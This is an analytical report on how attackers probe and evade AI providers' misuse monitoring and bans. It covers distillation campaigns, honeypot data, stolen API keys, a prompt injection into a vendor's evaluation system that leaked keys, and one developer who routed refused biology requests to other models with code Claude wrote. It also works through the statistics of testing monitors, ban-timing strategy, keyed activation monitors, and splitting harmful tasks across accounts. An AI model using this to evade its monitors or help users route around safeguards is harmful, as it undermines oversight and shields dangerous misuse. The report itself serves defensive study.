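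Chen and Li's complaint about evidence is strongest for the claims about the Chinese state. The agencies say only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", and SecureWorld notes that they present no direct evidence of state direction. The claims about the companies are much more specific, naming models, periods and tactics. That detail makes them easier to refute but doesn't prove them.

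Evidence from China supports the view that distillation was extensive. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) examines Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 that describe distilling leading models, including by adversarial means. In November, Radar Digital's *China expands use of US AI models for training* reported on an investigation of more than 300 documents that reached a similar conclusion about the scale of distillation. Papers about training methods are much less likely to record how a company studied a provider's bans, so the claims about testing still rest on Anthropic and the agencies.

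### Attackers who aren't copying a model

Most attackers don't need millions of answers. A spy, a fraudster or someone working on a dangerous virus may want only a few, which makes large-scale testing less useful to them and can also make testing riskier.

The campaigns that Anthropic describes mostly collected answers to coding and reasoning tasks, and a single request of that kind looks unremarkable, unlike a request about a dangerous virus. In May 2026 Anthropic's biological classifier blocked every exchange in which someone sought help with a grant application for research that would alter the chikungunya virus, including its ability to spread. Investigators looked further anyway, partly because the researchers planned to do the work at a military institute, and discovered a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models. Since one blocked request exposed the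 whole service, sending twelve thousand variations of it would be a poor way to test the defences without being noticed.

The methods for surviving a ban carry over much better. Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform and worked with partners to take down its relays. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. The scientists who used the platform also continued to reach Claude through business partners whose agreements kept their conversations out of Anthropic's records. This is the same resilience that Alibaba's operators showed, in a service whose purpose was to sell access.

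The operator also used other models for requests that Claude would refuse. The platform's customers disliked being blocked, so before the ban its developer had built a fallback that sent these requests to a competitor. After the ban, the developer sent biology requests to more permissive models and wrote an automated test of the system. The test fed the platform prompts that Claude normally rejects and failed if any reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developer had described to it as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

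This test checked the platform's own routing, not Anthropic's defences. But to build it, the developer needed some knowledge of what Claude refuses, presumably from earlier blocks. When such a system works, Anthropic never receives the forbidden requests, and the attacker has little reason to keep probing. The provider would see fewer blocked requests and might conclude that fewer people were asking for dangerous help, even though those requests were going elsewhere.

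Another of Anthropic's cases suggests that attackers also move to weaker models from the same provider. A researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, all through models in Anthropic's weakest class. When Anthropic retired one of these, the researcher moved to another. Anthropic takes this as evidence that its safeguards push such people towards less capable models. That is plausible, but Zhipu's staff gave a reason and Anthropic doesn't report that this researcher did. The researcher may have used the weaker models because they were cheaper or good enough.

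Some users finish so quickly that the speed of a ban hardly matters. Anthropic found a relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Its operators logged in through proxies that they shared with a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned. One customer used the relay to draft an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus, in about an hour. Such a customer doesn't need to learn how long an account survives, because they keep the document even if the relay later loses the account.

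## What honeypots, stolen keys and banned accounts show

A honeypot is a decoy system that researchers set up to record what attackers do to it. Honeypots provide evidence about attackers that doesn't depend on what AI providers choose to publish. Ordinary users have no reason to contact a honeypot, so nearly all of its visitors are searching the internet for the kind of system it imitates, either to attack those systems or just to count them.

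Two teams have built decoys that imitate Ollama, a popular program for running AI models on your own computer. Ollama has no login by default, and it can pass requests to models in the cloud. If an owner leaves an Ollama server open to the internet, strangers can use its models for free.

### Harmless questions to decoy servers

GreyNoise, a company that tracks internet scanning and attacks, recorded 91,403 sessions on its decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. One of the two campaigns it identified tried to make the decoys connect to outside servers. GreyNoise thinks the people behind it were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters, whom companies pay for reporting flaws.

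The other campaign was much larger. Two internet addresses produced 80,469 sessions in the eleven days from 28 December, or 88% of the total. The operator tried more than 70 model endpoints (the addresses at which software reaches a model) and requested models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GreyNoise concluded that the operator was looking for misconfigured proxy servers that would give unauthorized access to commercial models.

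The operator most often sent "hi", which the decoys received 32,716 times. In other messages, the operator asked how many states the United States has, how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", or which model was answering.

Questions like these suit someone checking for access, because any answer proves that the server works. A greeting costs almost nothing, no model refuses it, and a new customer might well type the same thing. The question about strawberries can also help identify the model, because weaker models tend to get it wrong. GreyNoise thinks the operator kept the questions innocuous to avoid setting off security alerts.

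That makes the campaign poor evidence that anyone was testing a provider's misuse monitoring. To test a monitor, an attacker has to send something it might flag. The harmless questions could have been the control in such an experiment, but there is no sign of any requests that a monitor might flag. The decoys also had no accounts to ban. If a decoy had been a real proxy server with a paid API key, the greeting would have reached the provider as part of the owner's traffic, and the provider would have had no reason to object.

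GreyNoise calls the operator a professional who was building a list of targets, mainly because both addresses had a long history of attacks on more than 200 known software flaws. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems*, a newsletter post, went further and treated the finding as confirmation. The history is a good reason to suspect bad intentions, but hosting companies rent the same address to different customers over time, so some of the earlier attacks may have come from someone else. We can only guess what the operator meant to do with the list.

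Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) found much the same pattern in a longer study, *OllamaDrama*. They ran four decoys for 84 days, from the end of June to 20 September 2026, two on a commercial cloud service and two on a university network. In each place, one decoy gave fixed answers, while the other kept track of each visitor and could do simple sums or repeat a phrase. None had a real AI model behind it. The researchers timed a real Ollama server and added similar delays to the decoys, because answering too fast would reveal that they were fake.

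The four decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses. About 79% of the interactions were only checks of which models were available or which software version was running. Another 56,063 were prompts for a model to do something, more than half of them arithmetic. Some visitors attacked, for instance by trying to install cryptocurrency-mining software or read files containing passwords. Only 19 prompts were for plainly harmful content, such as instructions for making illegal drugs.

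Those 19 prompts, about one in every 3,000 requests to a model, are the closest either study comes to showing a test of safeguards. But they could only have tested whether the model would answer, because no company monitors a model that someone runs on their own server.

About 1,500 other requests were to write a random string of letters backwards. Elzer and colleagues think that visitors used simple tasks like this to confirm that a server worked or to identify the model. The task would also expose many honeypots, because nobody can prepare the answer for a random string in advance. If some visitors used it for that purpose, they were checking whether researchers, rather than an AI provider, were watching them.

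A decoy that imitated a provider more fully might catch real probing. Elzer and colleagues mention HIVE-AI, a honeypot that copied the interfaces of five services, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and collected 16,682 attack requests in twenty days. Its designers mainly wanted to test a method for analysing the traffic. In a more ambitious version, researchers could hand out accounts, ban them at different speeds, and see which visitors changed their behaviour in response.

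### How long a stolen key lasts

A working API key is worth far more to an attacker than an open server. Anthropic describes two cases that give some idea of how long stolen keys stay useful.

The ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for roughly three weeks. In that time, they broke into a French retail chain, continued an attack on a nonprofit organisation and worked on an online shop for stolen card details.

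The other case involved a lone French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, and the hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. Software the hacktivist had written searched public software packages for keys their owners had left exposed, checked which ones worked and switched between them.

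The campaign lasted a month, but with several keys in rotation, each might have lasted a day or the whole month. Three weeks is a better measure of how long a key lasts, but it comes from a single key, and Anthropic doesn't say why its use ended.

A thief's requests look like the owner's, so the provider sees only an established account that has started sending more requests or different ones. If the owner is a software company, requests about security flaws may be part of its normal work. The hacktivist switched between keys, which spread the extra traffic across several owners' accounts and would have made the increase on each one smaller. The provider also has to be more careful about banning these accounts than fraudulent ones, because a ban would cut off the victim.

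The key's owner may notice the theft before the provider does, but perhaps only when the bill arrives. Replacing the key doesn't always end the theft. In one scheme that Anthropic found, criminals set up websites offering discounted AI access and persuaded visitors to install a malicious program. If a victim's login was reset, the program collected the new one.

Stolen keys are a poor way to measure a provider's detection. A key may stop working because the provider noticed something, because the owner did, because the owner replaces keys on a schedule, or because the account reached its spending limit. The thief learns about the provider's detection only in the first case, and may be unable to tell it from the other three. Someone with hundreds of keys could calculate their average lifetime and use it to plan how many to steal, but the average wouldn't show how much of the detection was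 the provider's and how much was its customers'.

### The market in access

Some criminal groups now focus almost entirely on stealing AI access. According to Anthropic, they often sell it through brokers, who supply fraudulent resellers. The resellers switch to new keys and logins as the old ones run out. People planning cyberattacks also buy from the brokers.

Most of these resellers' keys come from legitimate customers who accidentally published them in code, apps or websites. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to search them for passwords and keys. The group's members tested what they found before using or selling it, and graded it by resale value. Anthropic doesn't describe the messages they used to test AI keys, but a message as short as "hi" would be enough to check whether a key works.

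Buyers of resold access can't trust the sellers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, which Anthropic calls GTG-50021, offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. Customers in such a market have good reason to ask a model what it is and give it a few small puzzles, so these checks are normal for buyers as well as thieves.

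The same fraud may also appear in the honeypot data. Elzer and colleagues recorded 172 hidden instructions telling the model to pretend to be a more capable one, either Kimi K2.7 Code or GLM 5.2, and treat them as role-playing attacks. Someone could also use these instructions to sell access to a stranger's free model as if it were a better one, though there is no evidence that anyone sold anything.

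### Attacks on AI companies and their suppliers

A Russian-speaking, financially motivated group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 used to break into hotel booking and financial technology platforms, then turned to the AI industry. Anthropic reports that the group planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated system for evaluating models, causing it to reveal the keys it held for several AI providers. The group then switched its own work to the stolen keys and continued attacking the vendor and other targets.

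The attacker then repeated the method against roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, with small changes for each. Its stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed. Anthropic says that the attacker never got into Anthropic's systems, and that the stolen keys belonged to customers.

As in the distillation trial of twelve thousand requests, the attacker found something that worked and then used it on a larger scale. But this sequence tested suppliers' security, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the attacker was studying how Anthropic detects misuse or how fast it bans accounts. The attacker's speed still matters for defence, because a supplier that takes a week to investigate a break-in can't warn the other twenty-nine in time.

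In April 2026 other outsiders did gain access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had given only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted a commentator who said the access had required only a contractor, a pattern in web addresses and a lucky guess. If that is right, the intruders got around Anthropic's restrictions through a weak point outside the model, much as GTG-50020 had hoped to do.

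The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems in October 2026 was openly a test. Cathedral, a security startup whose founders had worked for the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, carried it out as part of Anthropic's programme for outside researchers who look for security flaws. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that Cathedral's AI agents got in through ordinary third-party software that Anthropic used for administration, sales and personnel. They reached meeting transcripts, salary details and internal messages about advanced models.

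In a draft report, Cathedral called this a wake-up call for every company in the United States, according to Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said Cathedral had reached only a limited set of systems and exaggerated what the findings meant for national security. Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations, source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

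The two companies also disagree about Cathedral's conduct, and the fullest account of the dispute is in the Chinese news site Ifeng's *AI startup Cathedral says it breached Anthropic's internal systems within 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking some of the programme's rules and of not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Washington Post, which broke the story. He thought the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

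Both sides have something to gain from their version, since Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic needs customers to trust it with their data. Stamos has less at stake, and his view fits the facts that neither side disputes.

It is less clear how quickly Anthropic noticed. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "Our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us", and reports that the spokesperson said Anthropic cut off access the same day. "The same day" could mean the day of the first alert or the day of Cathedral's report. Neither company has published the time between the first entry and the first alert, which would show how well the monitoring worked. The word "some" implies that the monitoring missed part of the activity.

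Anthropic says Cathedral first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the twelve-hour figure covers only the successful attempt. Anthropic hasn't said whether it noticed the failed ones.

Cathedral learned something about Anthropic's response because it could see when its access ended. But watching for intruders in sales software differs from watching for misuse of Claude, and success or failure at one is weak evidence about the other.

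Programmes like this can also help real attackers. A ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that it had broken into and extorted. It apparently also read other people's bounty reports to prepare for attacks.

One person Fortune (2026) interviewed about the Mythos incident said that if a random online forum had got in, China already had. After the Cathedral intrusion, an unnamed Trump administration official told the Washington Post more cautiously that China might not be far behind. Both were guessing about what a capable rival could do, and neither offered evidence that one had done it.

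### The accounts Anthropic banned

Anthropic's study of banned accounts, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), covers many more attackers than the company's case reports do. It examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards found some of these accounts, and human investigators found others.

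Researchers at Anthropic summarized what each account had done and matched the summary to the techniques listed in MITRE ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the attacker's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. Because the points are added, an account can score fairly high even with no known victim. The score measures how worrying the misuse was and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

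The share of the accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, especially inside networks they have already broken into, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

Better detection could have contributed a lot to the shift. The first period had about one higher-risk account for every two low-risk ones, and the second had about five for every four. Even if attackers hadn't changed at all, the ratio would have shifted this much if Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching and documenting higher-risk accounts, relative to low-risk ones. That would be a big improvement in half a year, but some improvement is likely because Anthropic was developing new classifiers for cyberattacks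 during the study.

Guru and colleagues support their interpretation by noting that techniques used inside a victim's network became more common, while building malicious tools became less common. These figures come from the same 832 accounts, so they have the same weakness. Claude also improved during the year, and because the score includes the model's contribution, the same people could have scored higher by using a better model. That would be a real increase in danger, but it wouldn't mean more dangerous people had arrived.

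The study also lists the growing number of attackers as a finding, but its evidence is mainly the rising share of risky accounts, and a share can rise while the total falls. It uses "account" and "actor" almost interchangeably, although one attacker may have many accounts, as the pools of accounts used for distillation show.

Among the banned accounts, 84.4% had used Claude for "defense evasion", the largest category in the study. In MITRE's catalogue, this term means evading a victim's security, for example by disguising malicious code so that antivirus software doesn't recognise it. The figure is therefore not evidence that the accounts were probing or trying to evade Anthropic's safeguards. Guru and colleagues classified what the accounts did to their victims and did not report whether the accounts tested those safeguards.

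### The attackers who are missing

All 832 accounts belonged to people Anthropic caught, so we can't tell from the study how many others it missed. Suppose, for simplicity, that these were all the malicious accounts Anthropic found that year. The study would look the same whether Anthropic had caught nine in ten of about 920 malicious accounts or one in a hundred of more than 83,000.

The 832 accounts are only some of those that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse. Guru and colleagues chose them because there was enough detail about each to identify the techniques. An account that Anthropic banned after two requests would probably have left too little to analyse, so the study may underrepresent the clumsiest attackers and those Anthropic stopped fastest.

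The accounts Anthropic missed may well differ from the ones in the study. Guru and colleagues found that the most dangerous attackers often looked ordinary in the number and type of techniques they used. GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage operation, got the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out for how it had automated the work. So some of the attackers Anthropic missed are probably dangerous too.

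Calculating the time to detection from bans would have the same problem. The study doesn't report how long the accounts lasted, and even if it did, the average would be too short because it would leave out accounts still running undetected. An attacker who timed the bans in their own pool of accounts would have better data on this, since they would also know which accounts had survived.

Honeypots miss people for a different reason. They record only the visitors who find them, and those are mostly people who scan large parts of the internet indiscriminately. An attacker who buys accounts from a reseller, or signs up with a false identity, has no need to contact one. In the study by Elzer and colleagues, 65% of the addresses reached only one of the four decoys, and 8% reached all four. No decoy recorded more than about half of the addresses, so a fifth decoy would probably have recorded many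 new ones.

A few addresses also dominate the totals. One sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, more than a fifth of all the requests the four decoys recorded. In the GreyNoise data, two addresses account for nearly nine in ten sessions. If the one operator behind them had been inactive in January, GreyNoise would have reported far less interest in AI servers, but almost the same number of attackers.

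Outsiders occasionally find what a provider's own monitoring has missed. Anthropic removed an account that a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic was using to produce daily propaganda for a radio station. It first identified the operation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner. Anthropic then built automated detection based on the operation's behaviour, which suggests that its existing monitors hadn't been enough to find it.

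## What a probe can teach an attacker, in theory

Providers see only the attackers they catch, and attackers also get incomplete evidence from their own tests. If an attacker runs a few tests and loses no accounts, the monitor may be weak or the attacker may have been lucky. Simple probability shows how much of the result luck can explain.

Suppose the provider catches each test with probability p, independently of the others. Then n tests all go undetected with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 5%, twenty tests all go undetected about 36% of the time, and sixty about 5% of the time. So a monitor that misses 19 out of 20 tests still catches almost two thirds of the attackers who run twenty. The rest have no tests caught and may conclude that the provider isn't monitoring them.

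An attacker doesn't know p and has to estimate it from the results. The usual method is to find the highest p at which a clean record would still have some minimum chance of occurring, conventionally 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on p is roughly 3/n. The bound is about 15% after twenty clean tests, 5% after sixty and 1% after three hundred.

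Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug safety researchers use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that seeing no cases of a side effect doesn't mean the drug never causes it.

The bound applies to a single request, but a campaign makes many. If p were 5%, a campaign of a hundred requests would escape detection less than 1% of the time. It would be simpler for an attacker to run the campaign than to test first, because being 95% confident of even a one-in-two chance of escaping would require more than four times as many clean tests as the campaign has requests. A nine-in-ten chance would require about 28 times as many.

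Attackers who treat accounts as disposable can learn faster, because they can accept some bans. If an attacker ran one test on each of sixty accounts and lost three, the best estimate of p would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 14%. That range is still wide, since an account would survive about seven tests on average at 14% and about a hundred at 1%.

### Where the model misleads the attacker

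Bans may come after the attacker has stopped waiting for them. Suppose the provider detects 5% of tests, but only a fifth of those detections lead to a ban before the attacker counts the remaining accounts. The attacker then sees a ban rate of 1%, and the chance of seeing no bans in sixty tests is 55% instead of 5%.

The tests may also not be independent. If all sixty accounts share a network route, the provider may catch all of them or none, depending on whether it notices the route. The attacker then learns little more from sixty passes than from one, and the upper bound on p after one clean test is 95%. Testing can even make the campaign easier to catch if the provider can link the campaign's accounts to the test accounts. Cross-account monitors have limits too, but the attacker can't tell from a clean record whether those limits have been reached.

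Some responses are hidden from the attacker. Stein, Chen and Mangla's *Facebook Immune System* (2011) describes how Facebook could let a suspected phishing account see its own messages while hiding them from everyone else, so the attack would appear to be working to an attacker who checked the account. AI providers can do something similar by altering the answers they give to suspected copiers, as US agencies recommend.

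A provider can also change its monitors between the test and the campaign, so a test result gets less reliable with age. Facebook built its system so that engineers could load new models and rules without restarting it, because attackers changed their methods quickly.

An attacker's most serious error is to use a small test to judge a monitor that reacts only to scale. If a monitor flags accounts that send more than 500 requests a day, it will never flag an account that sends twenty. The attacker could repeat that test a thousand times on unconnected accounts and still not learn whether the monitor would catch a campaign that sends 5,000 requests a day from each. To find out, the attacker would have to test at the campaign's scale, which brings most of its cost and risk. According to Anthropic, sustained activity gave away the 2025 espionage operation, so a short trial might well have gone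 undetected.

All of these errors make the provider look weaker than it is. But providers also ban accounts for other reasons, such as a bad payment card or an unsupported location, and an attacker who counts those bans as detections will overestimate the monitor.

### Ban now or later?

A fast, visible ban stops the harm, but it also lets the attacker know that the provider noticed and helps them work out why. If an attacker tries twenty variations of a request each day, a ban within a minute points to the latest one. Waiting a week to ban them leaves about 140 candidates, but lets them keep getting answers during that week.

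The best experiment on this was run on Instagram. *Following Their Footsteps* (DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues, 2018) studied five businesses that sold likes and followers. Customers gave these businesses their passwords, and the businesses used the accounts to like posts and follow people. The researchers, some of whom worked at Facebook, divided Instagram accounts into ten equal groups. In one group, Instagram blocked excessive activity immediately. In another, it allowed excessive follows but removed them a day later. A third group was a control. On networks that ordinary users also used, "excessive" meant more activity in a day than 99% of ordinary accounts.

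When Instagram blocked follows, the businesses immediately cut their activity to just below the threshold and then kept probing it, in a way that suggested automated software. One business took three weeks to react to blocked likes, perhaps because it first had to write software to detect the blocks. None reacted to the delayed removals during the six-week experiment, or when Instagram later applied them to 90% of the businesses' customers for a week.

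This is good evidence that delay can hide detection from commercial abusers who are looking for it. It is weaker evidence for delaying account bans by an AI provider, because Instagram was removing follows rather than banning accounts. Removing a fake follow undoes most of the harm, but an AI provider can't take back an answer it has already given.

After some months of immediate blocking, all the businesses had escaped the blocks by moving their likes to other networks, one of them through a large proxy network. But one business could no longer deliver reliably and stopped taking payments, so immediate blocking wasn't a complete failure. DeKoven and colleagues still favour delay as a long-term strategy, because it gives abusers much less information about how the platform detects them.

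Facebook's engineers put more weight on speed, because a phishing attack spreads as it captures more accounts. Stein and colleagues would rather accept a 2% false alarm rate today, while an attack affects 1,000 users, than wait a day for a 1% rate, when it affects 100,000. To get around the dilemma, they acted quickly but hid the action, as with the phishing messages that only the sender could see. This works when a provider can stop the harm without the attacker noticing, which is difficult when the answer itself is harmful.

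Official advice on network break-ins also favours secrecy. In guidance published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2020), agencies from five countries advise organisations to collect evidence first, then limit the damage without tipping off the intruder.

### What game theory adds

Game theorists have studied the same problem for network intrusions. *Cyber Deception* (Zhu, 2022) presents a game that Zhu designed with Karel Horák and Branislav Bošanský. An intruder moves through three layers of a company's network without knowing whether the defender has noticed. The intruder can go deeper, quietly steal data, or do immediate damage and reveal themselves. A defender who has noticed can evict the intruder or let them stay and feed them false data.

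If the defender always evicts intruders immediately, anyone still inside can infer that they haven't been noticed and keep stealing. Zhu et al. call this the "curse of exclusion". If the defender never evicts anyone, the intruder eventually realises that the data is probably false and does immediate damage instead. The defender's best strategy is to randomise evictions, letting confident intruders stay and becoming more likely to evict them as they grow suspicious. This keeps the intruder's estimate of the chance that they have been detected close to 50%. Intruders also worry less about detection as they approach their goal, which makes them easier to deceive.

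*Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (Iqbal, Gunn and colleagues, 2019), a survey of such games, points out another drawback of immediate eviction: the intruder can return knowing more about what the defender detects.

The result applies only partly to AI providers. In the game, the defender can make the stolen data worthless, so letting the intruder stay does fairly little harm. A provider that leaves a campaign running usually keeps giving the attacker real answers, so the case for being unpredictable is stronger than the case for waiting.

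Defenders can also randomise what triggers an alarm. *Optimal strategies for detecting data exfiltration by Internal and External Attackers*, by Durkota, Lisý and colleagues, models a thief who uploads stolen data from a company's computer. The monitor raises an alarm when uploads exceed a threshold within a certain period. A thief who knows a fixed threshold can stay just below it, as the Instagram businesses did. Iqbal and colleagues report that varying the threshold randomly reduced data theft by 30% compared with a fixed one. The model limits false alarms, so the improvement doesn't come from simply making the monitor stricter.

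The numbers in these games deserve less trust than the reasoning. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) argues that models of deception assign arbitrary payoffs, not directly tied to financial losses or standard measures of how serious a vulnerability is. These models also usually assume perfectly rational players. The right delay may also change during a campaign, because deception costs money and can become less effective over time (Yang and Zhu, *When to Deceive*, 2025).

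The choice between banning an attacker immediately and waiting can be illustrated with hypothetical numbers in arbitrary units. Suppose a campaign does one unit of harm for each day it continues after detection. An immediate ban prevents this harm, but what the attacker learns from it leads to ten units of harm to the provider later. Waiting a week reduces that later harm to two units.

| Response (illustrative costs) | Harm while waiting | Cost of what the attacker learns | Total | Total if harm is five units a day |
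|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban immediately | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ban after seven days | 7 | 2 | 9 | 37 |
| Choose randomly, with equal chances | 3.5 | 4 | 7.5 | 21.5 |

Choosing randomly leads to the least total harm when an attacker does one unit of harm a day, and an immediate ban is by far the best choice at five. Below about 0.6 units a day, always waiting would be best. The advantage of randomising depends on the assumption that attackers who don't know which kind of ban they are facing should find both harder to interpret. The table therefore counts the harm from what they learn as four units. If they learned as much from each kind of ban as before, that figure would be six, the average of ten and two, and randomising would never be better than both alternatives.

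A provider therefore shouldn't have one policy for every kind of misuse. It may be sensible to wait a week before banning a spammer, but not before stopping someone from developing a dangerous virus. A provider can also block a dangerous answer at once and delay the ban. The attacker then learns that the request was blocked, but not whether the provider has linked their other accounts to this one.

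### Monitors with a secret key

Attackers who have a copy of the monitor can avoid all of these risks. Many of the most widely used guard models, which classify requests and answers as safe or unsafe, are public. An attacker can run one on their own computer, try thousands of disguised requests and send the provider only those that pass, so the provider never sees the failed attempts.

*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) uses a secret key to try to prevent this kind of rehearsal. The approach follows the cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key.

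As a model writes, its internal activity can be recorded as long lists of numbers, each of which can be treated as a direction in a space with many dimensions. The provider uses the key to pick a random secret direction. It then trains the model so that the model's activity points towards that direction when it writes something harmful and away from it otherwise, while changing the model's ordinary behaviour as little as possible. The monitor measures how closely the activity matches the secret direction, averages this over the answer with more weight on later words, and flags the answer if the average is above a threshold.

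An attacker who knows the method can choose their own key, build a similar monitor and practise against it. But two random directions in such a large space are almost always nearly perpendicular, so learning to avoid one teaches the attacker very little about how to avoid the other.

Aremu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small public model, with every monitor set to a 1% false alarm rate. They compared their method with two public guard models and with ActProbe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activity but has no key. The attacks came from an automated search that repeatedly rewrote harmful requests. One version of the search did not take the monitor into account, while the other tested its rewrites against a substitute monitor. For the new method, the substitute was a monitor with the wrong key. The table shows the share of harmful answers that each monitor missed.

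| Monitor | Secret key | Missed when the search ignored the monitor | Missed when the search used a stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | No | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | No | 88% | 79% |
| ActProbe | No | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermarking | Yes | 68% | 37% |

The 37% is an average, and results for individual pairs of keys ranged from 24% to 59%. When the attacker practised against the right key, every attack that passed the rehearsal by construction also passed the real monitor.

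The headline comparison, 37% against at least 79%, overstates the keyed monitor's advantage, because a sensible attacker would skip the rehearsal and use the ordinary search, which evaded the keyed monitor 68% of the time. The mismatch between keys explains why rehearsal didn't help, but not why it made the attacks so much less effective. The test also understated how vulnerable the two public guard models are, because the stand-in was a smaller relative of Qwen3Guard. With an exact copy, an attacker could find requests that are sure to pass. The keyed monitor still performed better than the public models. Its main benefit is that it stops attackers from gaining by rehearsal, but it missed about two thirds of the harmful answers from the most effective attack.

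Practising against several keys at once didn't help much either. Of 1,000 candidate requests, only 16 produced harmful answers that evaded four different keys, and six of those 16 (37.5%) also evaded a fifth. That rate is almost the same as with one key, though 16 cases are far too few to rule out a moderate improvement.

The extra training lowered the model's score by 2.2 percentage points on a programming test and by 1.3 to 1.7 points on two mathematics tests, but left its score on a general reasoning test essentially unchanged. Checking an answer takes almost no extra computation, since the provider has already computed the activity that the monitor uses.

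All these results assume that attackers can send the model as many requests as they like but never learn which answers the real monitor flagged. Aremu and colleagues make no claim about attackers who can query the monitor. A provider that blocked every flagged answer would give attackers that ability, and an immediate ban would reveal nearly as much. Attackers could practise on the real monitor, keep the requests that passed and gradually learn to avoid the secret direction without knowing the key. A keyed monitor is therefore better suited to silent review or delayed bans than to visible blocks.

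A secret key would also add less at a company like Anthropic or OpenAI than at one that hosts public models. Outsiders don't have copies of the leading companies' models or internal monitors, so they already have to guess at much of what they would need for a rehearsal. The key would matter more if someone stole a monitor or built a close imitation. If the key leaked, or attackers learned too much from bans, the provider could choose a new one but would have to retrain the model. Retraining takes about four hours on a single graphics processor for the small model in the study and would be a much bigger job for a frontier model.

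## Experiments on detecting activity spread over many accounts

A secret key makes it harder for attackers to rehearse attacks against a monitor, but the monitor still checks only one answer at a time. Such monitors have become fairly good. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one that reads a model's internal activity while the model works. When set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, it caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in the paper's test, while a monitor that used another AI model to read the text caught 72.7%.

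An attacker can evade even an excellent monitor that reads one conversation at a time by dividing the task, as GTG-1002 did in 2025. One account might ask what a log file shows, another might ask for help tidying a script, and a third might ask how to check that a list of passwords still works. System administrators ask for all of these things, and if an attacker's request is identical to an administrator's, the text alone can't distinguish them. The harm comes from combining the answers, which the attacker does on their own computer.

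A provider therefore has to combine evidence from many conversations, and to do that it has to decide which ones belong together. It can group them by account, by the content of the requests, or by a change in topic that several accounts share. Researchers have tried all three, with mixed results.

### Remembering what one user has asked

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, studied the simplest case, in which the attacker uses many conversations but only one account. They first had to write their own test questions, because leading models refused almost none of the questions in a widely used set about dangerous biology and cybersecurity, and many other safety tests were so easy that an attacker could get the answers from a free model.

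The researchers generated thousands of new biology questions and kept those that met three conditions. Safety-trained Claude models had to refuse the question, several strong models that would answer it had to agree on the answer, and weak models had to get it wrong in at least four of five attempts. About 1% of the questions, 50 in total, met all three. In the simulated attack, a weak model broke each question into harmless-looking ones, put those to a strong model and worked out the answer from the replies. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered about 1% of the 50 questions correctly, mostly because it refused. The weak model got about half of them right when it used GPT-5 as the strong model.

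The researchers then tested whether a monitor could recognise the harmless-looking questions, scoring it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard, a public guard model, scored only 0.60 on these questions and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks (requests disguised to get past a model's refusals). Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.89, but a real provider would rarely have such well-matched examples.

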